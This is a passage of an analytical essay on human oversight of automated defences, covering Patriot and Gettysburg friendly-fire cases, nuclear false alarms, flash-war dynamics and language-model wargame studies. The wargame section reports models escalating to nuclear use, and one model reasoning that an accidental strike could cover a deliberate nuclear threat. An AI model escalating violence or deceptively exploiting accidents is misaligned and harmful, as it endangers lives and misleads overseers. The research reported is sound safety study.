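Hawley also gives a different account of how Lieutenant Nathan White, the Navy pilot, died near Karbala. Central Command found that the control centre ordered two missiles fired, but Hawley says nobody meant to fire. In Hawley's account, commanders wanted a second look before any launch after the Tornado was shot down, so batteries kept their launchers on standby but left the computer in automatic mode. When a false missile track appeared, the officer directing the battle ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the computer was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired without a further order. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile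 and homed in on White's jet instead.

If Hawley is right, the extra human check helped to cause the accident. The check depended on one control, and the officer had either never learned what that control would do or had forgotten in the rush. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do.

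Patriot's rules required "positive human control" throughout, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and Hawley writes that developers and commanders were satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the console. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic.

### Giving control back to the crew

The most direct remedy was a new setting called Weapon Safe, which stops the computer from firing until an operator consents to that particular engagement. It does what the standby launchers were supposed to do, without the trap, and moves the crew from on the loop to in the loop. But consent is only a formality if operators always give it, so Hawley's team emphasised expertise at least as much.

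Hawley's team used "expertise" to mean the ability to think critically about a developing situation, which is different from performing a drill correctly. The Army's own board had criticised Patriot training for its rote drills. The team built a demonstration course around deliberate practice, with expert soldiers as instructors, and tried it on soldiers from an operational unit with good results. The Army then allowed units to buy the extra training equipment but mostly ignored the new teaching method. It also kept moving people to other jobs too soon. Armed Forces Journal puts the time needed to become merely competent at several years of full-time work, and few operators stayed that long.

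The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which Hawley thinks may have been the most important change, and began teaching trainees how to question the computer's classification of a track. But when the Army tested later software upgrades, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when the test departed from its script. As of 2017, Hawley did not think the Army had solved the problem.

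Tighter human control can also stop crews from firing in time. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. The restriction did no harm because Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles, but if it had, crews would often have had no time to ask. Hawley supports heavy automation against large missile salvos because a crew that examined every target could not keep up.

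He cites organisations such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers as models. People there stay wary even when all is going well, and they look for small errors before these grow. That is good advice, but such habits do not always last through a hard deployment. A cruiser in the carrier *Harry S. Truman*'s own group shot down one of its jets, and the carrier then lost two more in accidents on board in the spring of 2025. One rolled out of the hangar into the sea, and the other went over the side when an arresting wire failed.

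### What went wrong on the Gettysburg

The USS *Gettysburg* directed air defence for the ships around the carrier *Truman* in the Red Sea. On 21 December 2024, the *Truman*'s aircraft attacked the Houthis, an Iranian-backed rebel movement in Yemen, who responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crews expected. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and other press reports describe what followed, drawing on the investigation the Navy released in December 2025.

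Shortly before midnight Greenwich time, as some of the American jets were coming back to land, the *Gettysburg*'s crew mistook two of them for cruise missiles and fired at both within about a minute. The two men in the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The crew of the second saw the explosion and then a missile coming towards them. The pilot switched on the afterburners and decided to wait one more second before ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. Air Force Times reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

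Two systems should have shown that the jets were friendly. One was Link 16, a data network through which aircraft and ships exchange positions and identities. It had been unreliable for weeks, and that evening it was down from about six until just after nine. The other was IFF, which had been failing intermittently in several ways on the *Gettysburg*. The sailors on watch did not know IFF was not working. They thought every friendly aircraft had already landed, and their displays labelled the two jets "unknown".

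A rough calculation shows how much that ignorance matters. In the invented example for the Tornado, a match with a missile's profile had an evidence ratio of 50 and silence on IFF had a ratio of 100, which made 5,000 together. If the ship's own equipment misses half of all friendly replies, a friendly jet seems silent half the time. A missile is always silent, so silence then has a ratio of only 2, and the total falls to 100. A crew that does not know about the fault would overestimate its evidence by a factor of 50. Real missiles had been arriving that night, so the crew had good reason to fire on weaker evidence than in Iraq, but that did not justify misjudging the evidence so badly.

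Other sources of information were poor too. The ship had restricted its main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored full coverage only shortly before it fired. A radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and took no part in planning the attack on Yemen. When commanders reassigned some of the returning strike jets to hunt drones, the captain was surprised enough to call his superiors.

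People elsewhere in the strike group could see the mistake. The group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where others had reported a cruise missile. Then someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch did not give an order to hold fire for almost five minutes, and TWZ reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, investigators found that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and thought the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot.

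That last criticism seems a little harsh, since the two launches were only about a minute apart. There was a better chance to catch the error before the captain fired, when someone with outside information could have told him that jets were still in the air and that the *Gettysburg*'s IFF was unreliable.

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given the information available, and the Navy relieved him in January 2025. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little cohesion and joint training, and a crew that did not speak up forcefully enough. It does not mention the equipment, but Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem extended well beyond the *Gettysburg* and that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system on these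 ships. A more careful captain might have discovered the fault and worked around it, as the investigators thought this one could have, but a safeguard that depends on every captain doing so is weak.

### When pilots choose the target

Taking the decision away from large automated systems does not remove the danger either. On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected and survived. A US Central Command statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many readers would take to mean missiles on the ground. Soon afterwards, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that unnamed sources suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter instead.

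TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relayed journalist Lara Seligman's report that a single jet fired three missiles, one at each F-15E, while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. TWZ could not confirm the report.

A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the event was "perplexing". A pilot who meets an unknown aircraft should query its IFF and, if no friendly reply comes, go and look at it. The former pilot said that even an aircraft that does not reply is not a lawful target until it shows hostile intent. Nobody has said publicly whether the F-15Es had their IFF on. Kuwait's forces were under strain, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in the country the day before. Central Command opened an investigation, but neither government appears to have published findings by 6 December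 2026.

On 4 December a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after several Iranian drone and missile attacks on shipping and American forces. The pilot ejected and is in good condition. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports Central Command's preliminary assessment that another US aircraft caused the loss through "incorrect targeting". Iran's armed forces had already said that a second F-16 fired by mistake, although an Iranian news agency gave a conflicting account. The full investigation is still under way, and Central Command has not explained how the mistake happened. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) adds that the Pentagon will now use "Incorrect Targeting" in place of "friendly fire".

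These cases do not show how people perform without machines, because fighter pilots also depend on radar, IFF and data links. The public accounts do not describe what the pilots' displays showed. No one has published how many similar decisions pilots got right, so we cannot tell whether people or automated batteries make this mistake more often. But if the reports from Kuwait are correct, one pilot acting on a false belief shot down more friendly aircraft in a few minutes than all the Patriot batteries did in the whole invasion of Iraq. Requiring a human decision for each shot does little to limit the damage when the same mistaken belief leads to every shot.

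### When approval is an independent check

If a supervisor has exactly the same information as the computer, and both apply the firing rule correctly, they will always agree, so the supervisor's approval prevents no errors. To be useful, the supervisor needs information that the computer lacks, a different way of testing the same information, or a better sense of how much harm an error would do.

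Several people in these cases had one of those advantages. In 2003 the officers of a Patriot battery south of Karbala had time to examine a supposed missile's flight data and held their fire. The *Truman* group's lawyer was looking at a picture that the *Gettysburg*'s crew did not have. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted a warning of American missiles in 1983, had an idea of what a real attack should look like.

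Adding supervisors is a poor substitute for this kind of independence. In a hypothetical case, a machine would make 100 false engagements if nobody intervened, and each supervisor catches 80 percent of the errors that a person could notice. No supervisor catches the errors that come from a shared fault, such as a dead IFF receiver that everyone believes is working. The table shows how many false engagements remain.

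| Share of errors from a shared fault | One supervisor | Two supervisors | Three supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 28 | 13.6 | 10.7 |
| 50% | 60 | 52 | 50.4 |

With no shared faults, the second supervisor removes four fifths of the remaining errors. If half the errors have a shared cause, the second supervisor removes only eight of the remaining 60 and the third removes fewer than two. A second radar or a reliable radio link to the carrier would help far more. Even the figures in the top row are optimistic, because they hold only if the second supervisor does not defer to the first.

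Supervisors who must approve each shot will sometimes stop one that the defence needed. In the earlier example, an air defence wrongly fires on one friendly sortie in 10,000, or about four in a war like that of 2003. A supervisor who catches 80 percent of these errors saves about three aircraft. If the same supervisor also blocks 5 percent of the shots at real missiles, or delays them too long, the expected loss with nine missiles is about half an interception, which is probably worth accepting to save three aircraft. With 900 missiles the expected loss is 45 interceptions, and the supervisor does more harm than good unless shooting down a friendly aircraft is at least about fourteen times as bad as letting a missile through.

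A crew should approve each shot when attacks are rare and stop doing so during a heavy salvo, which is roughly what Hawley recommends. But someone has to decide whether a heavy salvo has begun, and a false track can mislead that person too.

Slower defences are easier to supervise. A biologist who reviews a suspicious DNA order can telephone the laboratory that placed it and ask what the sequence is for. Before a cyber-defence agent disconnects a hospital's computers, an administrator may have a few minutes to call the ward. Human approval is useful in both cases because the answer comes through a channel that the software does not control. Approval adds very little if the administrator reads only the agent's own summary, because an AI system that has misjudged an intrusion can still write a clear and convincing explanation of it.

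## How a false warning could start a war

Patriot's mistakes in 2003 killed three airmen. A similar mistake in a nuclear warning system could kill millions, because the government receiving the warning may have only minutes to decide whether to launch its missiles before the reported attack would destroy them.

### From a sensor to a nuclear exchange

A false warning begins when a satellite or radar detects something that looks like a missile launch. Computers and duty officers assess it and alert senior commanders, who brief the country's leader. The leader can wait for more evidence or retaliate at once. If the leader retaliates, the rival's sensors detect a real attack, and the rival's leader faces the same choice. Better sensors can't help at that point because the second warning is true, so any check that could prevent the war has to work before the first launch.

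A large automated shield would feed more warnings into this chain, and its own actions could set off a rival's alarms. Russia went on high alert in 1995 when its radar detected a Norwegian rocket sent up to study the northern lights (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). A volley of interceptors fired at a false track could easily look more threatening than one research rocket.

### Five missiles from Montana

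Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off in a bunker south of Moscow. The Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites, called Oko, had reported the launch of a nuclear missile from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. They then reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command, had to judge whether the attack was real.

Petrov had about ten minutes to decide. He knew the system unusually well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department that wrote Oko's algorithms and spent most of his time adjusting its software. The Soviet military had put Oko into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready.

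*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives the usual explanation of the alarm. Nine Oko satellites took turns watching the American missile fields from elongated orbits. The one on duty, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 kilometres above a dark northern Europe and saw Montana at a grazing angle, near the edge of the Earth's disc. The designers had chosen this angle so that infrared sunlight reflected from the ground would pass through enough air to absorb most of it. The exhaust of a missile climbing above the atmosphere would still show up.

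That night was close to the autumn equinox, and the satellite, the missile field and the sun were in line. High clouds over Montana have little air above them to absorb light. At this angle they could act as mirrors, sending many times more sunlight into the sensor than clouds normally scatter. The clouds lit up one after another, and the computer counted each as a launch.

Forden and colleagues call this a guess, though it fits what the Soviet Union did next. In 1984 it apparently began to keep a backup satellite above a fixed point on the equator, over the eastern Atlantic. The backup saw the same missile fields from a very different direction, so reflected sunlight could not cause false warnings from both satellites at once. Engineers also rewrote the program to filter out such reflections.

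Petrov gave several reasons for his doubts. His superiors had often told him that an American attack would be massive, but the warning showed only five missiles. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he told The Washington Post. He also distrusted the satellites, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual.

The lack of a radar detection was probably weaker evidence of a false alarm than most accounts suggest. The radars could detect a warhead only after it rose above the horizon, which gave at most 15 minutes' warning, while the satellites gave about 30. Even a real missile would have gone undetected by radar for roughly the first 15 minutes, and Petrov had to decide before then. The radars could confirm his judgement later, but he seems to have based it mainly on the number of missiles and his low opinion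 of Oko. Sweeney writes that Petrov relaxed only about 23 minutes later, when the supposed missiles should already have hit.

### How much depended on Petrov

Nobody seriously disputes that Oko reported five launches and that Petrov judged them false. But the Soviet Union kept the incident secret until the early 1990s, and many of the details rest on what Petrov told journalists years later. The accounts disagree even about whom he told. Sweeney writes that Petrov chose not to notify his superiors. According to Russia Matters, the alerts went automatically to the General Staff, the military's central command. Forden and colleagues think this possible, because Petrov remembered the General Staff calling him for more information. If so, he could not have kept the alarm from his superiors, and his contribution was to tell them it was false.

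Soviet war plans are another reason to doubt that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war. At least three levels of command stood between his bunker and a decision to act, and any of them might have recognised the error. The Soviet Union had also built its forces mainly to survive an attack and retaliate afterwards. Soviet leaders could have responded to a warning alone with a preliminary command that prepared the forces to fire, but the plans required them to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching.

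Plans only partly show what frightened leaders would do. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, had ordered the KGB two years earlier to make signs of a Western nuclear attack its main concern. He believed that new American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes. A Soviet general recalled that the military's own 1983 exercise rehearsed a pre-emptive strike. Other General Staff officers remembered great tension but no sense that an attack was imminent, and one thought the KGB exaggerated because it knew little about military affairs. The National Security Archive found no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent even in November, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons.

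Petrov corrected a mistake before it reached people who were already expecting an attack, although he probably did not stop an imminent launch. To do so, he rejected the output of a computer whose designers were proud that it assessed attacks without human involvement. He believed that any of his colleagues would have reported the attack as real.

### The American alarms and the second sensor

Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles would have failed in the United States four years earlier. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning computers, and screens at several headquarters showed 2,200 Soviet missiles approaching. The warning looked like a real attack because the exercise was designed to simulate one. Crews prepared nuclear bombers for take-off before radars and satellites showed that no missiles were coming.

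A faulty 47-cent computer chip caused the next alarms. Podvig (2023) reconstructs them from declassified documents in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*. NORAD, the command that collected data from all the American warning sensors, checked its lines to the other command centres by constantly sending them a message containing the number of incoming missiles, which was normally zero. The chip began putting the digit 2 in that number at random.

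At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the duty officer had ordered the bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, and the crews shut the engines down. Then the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2:37 the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

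Every command post thought the data were wrong, yet the Pentagon's duty officer called a conference and, ten minutes later, raised it to the level that brings in senior commanders. A flying command post took off in the Pacific. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading. Three days later, the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and bomber crews started their engines a second time.

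A rule called dual phenomenology helped to stop these alarms. It requires that two kinds of sensor, working on different physical principles, detect an attack before commanders treat it as real. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, and radars detect the echo from its body. Sunlight on clouds can fool an infrared sensor but does not produce a radar echo.

Suppose satellites and radars each give ten false alarms a year, and each alarm lasts ten minutes. If the causes are unrelated, a satellite alarm and a radar alarm should overlap about once in 260 years. But if one satellite alarm in a hundred has a cause that also sets off a false radar alarm, they will overlap about once every ten years.

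The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 came from the computers that handled the sensors' data, so adding more satellites or radars would not have prevented them. Officers caught the errors by comparing their screens with data directly from the satellites and radars. A modern warning system that showed a commander only one combined assessment would remove that check, even if the assessment drew on hundreds of sensors.

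The rule also reduces warning time. If the Soviet Union had always waited for radar, it would have lost about half of the 30 minutes that its satellites were meant to provide. Officers can also have the right data and not rely on it. Podvig points out that duty officers in 1980 could see that the sensors reported no attack, but still gave great weight to a screen of random numbers. He sees no good reason for the second, higher-level conference. He also asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI, and nobody at NORAD could explain how the AI had reached it.

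### The chance of an accidental war

A simple formula shows how the risk builds up. If a country has *f* serious false alarms a year, and each has a chance *q* of getting past every check and causing a war, the chance of at least one such war in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *fq*)^*T*.

When *fq* is small, it is roughly the yearly chance of war. The chance of getting through a year without war is then about 1 − *fq*, and raising that to the power *T* gives the chance of getting through all *T* years. The table uses invented figures.

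| Serious false alarms a year (*f*) | Chance that all checks fail (*q*) | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 39% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.6% | 39% |

Neither input is easy to measure. The American warning centres held between 1,500 and 2,000 routine conferences a year in 1979 and 1980, and judged fewer than 100 events a year to be possible threats to North America. Bomber crews prepared to take off only during the 1979 alarm and the two in June 1980. So *f* could be anywhere from about 1.5 to nearly 100 a year, depending on which events count as serious, and *q* has to change with it, because most of those events never came close to causing a war.

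History provides even less evidence about *q*. The best-known serious false alarms on either side include two in June 1980 and one each in 1960, 1979, 1983 and 1995. In the 1960 case, an American radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a Soviet attack. None of the six caused a war, but at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that record is compatible with a *q* of up to 39 percent.

The best-known attempt to estimate the risk of a false alarm starting a nuclear war is *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013), by Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler. They modelled the steps by which a false alarm could lead either country to launch, using the rate of false alarms in published American records, how often the two countries had crises, and the chance that leaders would launch in response to an alarm. Their estimates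 of the yearly risk ranged from about 0.001 percent to 7 percent, depending partly on whether leaders would launch on a false alarm at any time or only during a crisis.

Over fifty years, the low figure gives a 0.05 percent chance of war and the high one 97 percent. A government cannot tell from a range this wide whether accidental war is a remote danger or a likely one. The most important input, how leaders would react, has the least evidence behind it. The model also had to rely mostly on American data, although Soviet and Russian systems may well have failed more often.

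The high end does look too high as an average for the whole nuclear age. At 7 percent a year, the chance of getting from 1960 to 2026 without an accidental war would be less than 1 percent. This argument has a weakness, because people can look back only on a history they survived. The risk also varies from year to year, and a few weeks of crisis may carry more risk than decades of calm. The model is most useful for comparing remedies. Halving *f* and halving *q* reduce the yearly risk by the same amount, whatever the true figures are.

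### When two automated defences react to each other

In each of these alarms, people had at least a few minutes to think. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, warns of a "flash war" in which they would have none, because autonomous weapons on two sides would react to each other so fast that fighting would spread before anyone could stop it. He took the idea from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped cause a steep fall in American share prices, most of which reversed within the hour.

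Suppose one country's air defence system mistakes a rival's surveillance drone for a missile and shoots it down. The rival's system registers an attack, switches on its targeting radars and starts jamming. The first system classifies these as signs of an imminent strike and fires at the radars. The rival's system then fires at the first country's launchers. Both systems have followed their rules, and the only mistake was identifying the drone as a missile.

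Whether such an exchange dies out depends on how strongly each system responds. If every response is 10 percent weaker than the action that provoked it, the fiftieth will have about half a percent of the original strength. If every response is 10 percent stronger, the fiftieth will have 117 times the original strength. At one response a second, fifty responses take less than a minute. Engineers who test each system alone may never see the problem, because it depends on the settings of both systems, and neither side will show the other its settings.

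*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that automated systems, human decisions and incomplete information could interact under pressure to cause escalation, even if no AI decides to start a conflict. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) adds that a proxy war, a smaller conflict in which great powers back the fighting parties, could escalate by accident if an autonomous weapon misidentified its target or attacked a great power's forces without authorisation.

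Exchanges can halt trading when prices move out of control. During the 2010 flash crash, a Chicago exchange halted trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Nobody has the authority to stop two armies in this way, so the two sides would have to agree on a pause beforehand.

A flash war also requires weapons that can hit the other side. A defence that can destroy only objects that enter its own airspace may shoot down a rival's drone or aircraft by mistake, but it cannot fire at the rival's radars and launchers. Limiting automatic fire to one's own territory would therefore remove most of the danger. Commanders may not accept that limit, because destroying a launcher is often easier than stopping everything it fires.

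### Why a shield can look like preparation for an attack

Jervis classed city defences as offensive because they free a nuclear state to threaten others. Even a weak shield can frighten a rival, because it protects its owner best when the owner attacks first. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and its enemy's shield can stop 200. If the country fires first, 800 get through, so the shield is almost useless. But if the enemy strikes first and destroys 85 percent of the warheads, the shield can stop all 150 that are left.

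A country in this position has good reason to launch as soon as it receives a warning, before it loses most of its missiles. That raises *q* for every false alarm. The builder of the shield may therefore have made accidental war more likely, even if it has no wish to attack.

American missile defence also includes action against missiles before they take off, which planners call "left of launch". The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the term to a 2014 memo between the heads of the Army and Navy. The term now covers cyberattacks, sabotage, and air or missile strikes on launchers. The military is increasingly using AI to predict launches and find targets. The first moves of such a defence would be very hard to tell from a first strike, since both begin by disabling the other side's missiles.

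In November 1983, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's manoeuvres were becoming "increasingly difficult to distinguish" from a real deployment for aggression. A national shield would constantly run drills and software updates, and a rival would have to decide whether each one was routine. Drexler's verified, step-by-step deployment would help the rival check the number of interceptors, but it would help much less in detecting a software change that aimed a defensive network at launchers in the rival's country.

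### Simulated crises with language models

Researchers can't test a flash war or a nuclear crisis on real governments, so they have run simulations in which language models make the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated eight fictional nations, all played by copies of the same model. They ran the experiment separately with each of five models. Over 14 simulated days, each nation chose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack.

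*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a study in which every model escalated at the start. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers. For a system that controls weapons, a rare outlier can matter more than the average. But the study is now mainly of historical interest, because the models of 2024 were far less capable than today's.

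*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

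At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. The table shows how often each model reached each level of escalation, as a share of its appearances.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
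| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Nuclear threats and attacks made the other side back down only a quarter of the time. In games with no time limit, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost to both rivals, but in games with a deadline it used them every time. A safety test without a deadline would have made it look much more restrained than it was.

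Payne also built accidents into the games. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more violent than intended, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way. In one, it had chosen strikes limited to military targets in the disputed territory, and the accident rule turned them into a full nuclear attack. Some models tried to exploit their own accidents, although people who plan for accidents usually assume that the side at fault will want to explain. In one game, Claude reasoned that its rival would mistake an accident for strategy, which could give cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

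The rules of the game account for some of this aggression. Each turn, territory moved towards the side that had chosen the more violent action, and a large enough lead won the game. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a player could win by launching alone, which is hardly true of a real nuclear war. Some prompts also included a warning that the player's opportunity might not come again. The results show that these models will use nuclear weapons when a game rewards it, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the models would do so otherwise.

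A newer study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), got very different results. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, written by experts in international relations. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences about threats to that country's survival. They put each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to every model five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models chose to make threats much more often, 8 to 22 percent of the time.

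Part of the difference is that a game has many turns. A player that used nuclear weapons on 2 percent of its turns would use them at least once in about 27 percent of games of average length in Payne's study. His three models used them in 64 to 86 percent of games. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models cannot explain the whole gap. Much of it must come from the scoring, the pressure of a continuing fight, or the story.

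The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found in the models' answers may matter more for defence than the averages. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. A commander who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Models also chose a nuclear threat or attack 31 percent of the time when they advised North Korea but 10 percent when they advised the United States, though this difference may partly reflect the countries' real policies.

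The language a model reasons in can change whether it recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same decision in a war over a fictional resource, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to discuss a strike when asked directly, so the experiment presented the decision as a move in an academic game. This framing got answers, but the models may have treated the decision as a game.

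Such simulations may be a poor guide to how deployed systems would behave, mainly because a model playing a fictional president may have learned from novels and strategy games that dramatic moves are expected. It also has no advisers who can object, and its decisions kill nobody. A real shield would rely mostly on software built to track and classify objects, and any language model attached to it would have its own instructions, data and limits. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested people on the same scenarios. An earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models more aggressive.

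The cause of the aggression is still unknown, according to *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), which reports a wargame in which AI players faced a border dispute between two nuclear powers. It could be the training data, the safety training, the prompt or the rules of the game, and each would call for a different remedy. Matlin (2026) reasonably argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that a wargame can reveal a model's failures, but passing one does not show that the model is safe to use.

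### Whether better AI would make false alarms rarer

The best argument for AI in early warning is that it would probably have prevented all of these alarms. Software given the positions of the sun and the satellite could have predicted the reflections of 1983. A program that compared the screens with the raw sensor data would have caught the 1980 fault within seconds, and would not have triggered a conference about missiles that had supposedly landed when there had been no explosion. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* predicts that AI-enabled warning and communication tools will offset some of the dangers of automation and, if they arrive in time, might even reverse the decline it forecasts in governments' ability to calm a crisis.

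In the formula, this lowers *f*, and better analysis could lower *q* as well. But fewer false alarms can also raise *q*, because operators who rarely see a system fail come to trust it too much, as Patriot's crews did. The officers of 1980 dealt with thousands of routine alerts and knew that their equipment made mistakes. To take invented numbers, suppose AI cuts serious false alarms from one a year to one every ten years, but the chance that people act on one rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. The yearly risk that people act on a false alarm then doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, even though false alarms have become rarer.

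AI can also produce false warnings. In September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had prepared that spring to seize a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. According to the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the cargo (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*). The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to write up the finding, and the report circulated within the military. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found the mistake.

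CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, treats the incident as a possible route to human extinction, which seems too strong because boarding one ship would not have made a nuclear exchange likely. But the case shows how a chatbot's guess can turn into an official report that no longer looks like a guess. Reviewers had time to catch the error because a ship moves slowly.

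Whether AI gives leaders more time is therefore as important as whether it is accurate. If software can assess a warning in ten seconds instead of five minutes, leaders could use the time saved to check the sensors or call the other government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may instead shorten response times, and Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, expect it to speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. Governments that fear a first strike will be tempted to use the saved minutes to launch sooner. They are less likely to do so if their missiles can survive an attack, as those on hidden submarines can, because they can then wait to find out whether the warning was true and still be able to retaliate.

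## When one shared defence fails everywhere at once

The faulty chip of 1980 caused false missile warnings at several command posts because their messages all went through the same equipment. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent components fail for the same reason. Defensive software is especially prone to it because millions of machines may run the same program.

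Security software has to watch everything an intruder might do, so it often runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. When an ordinary program fails, Windows closes it and keeps running, but a failure in the kernel stops the whole machine. Security software also loads very early in start-up, because malware that started first could hide from it. It needs constant updates too, and a customer who spends a month testing an update goes without its protection during that time.

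Failures that happen all at once are worse than the same number spread out over time. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a one in 1,000 chance of losing its computers on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one hospital is down on a typical day, and ambulances can go elsewhere. If all the hospitals depend on the same software and fail together, the average number of failures is the same, but every hospital loses its computers on the same day, on average once every 1,000 days, or nearly three years.

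### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. Microsoft estimated that it affected about 8.5 million Windows machines. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and television stations.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong. The company's Falcon product installs a program called a sensor on each machine. New versions of the sensor go through long testing, including Microsoft's certification. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends small files of detection rules to respond to new kinds of attack without changing the sensor's code.

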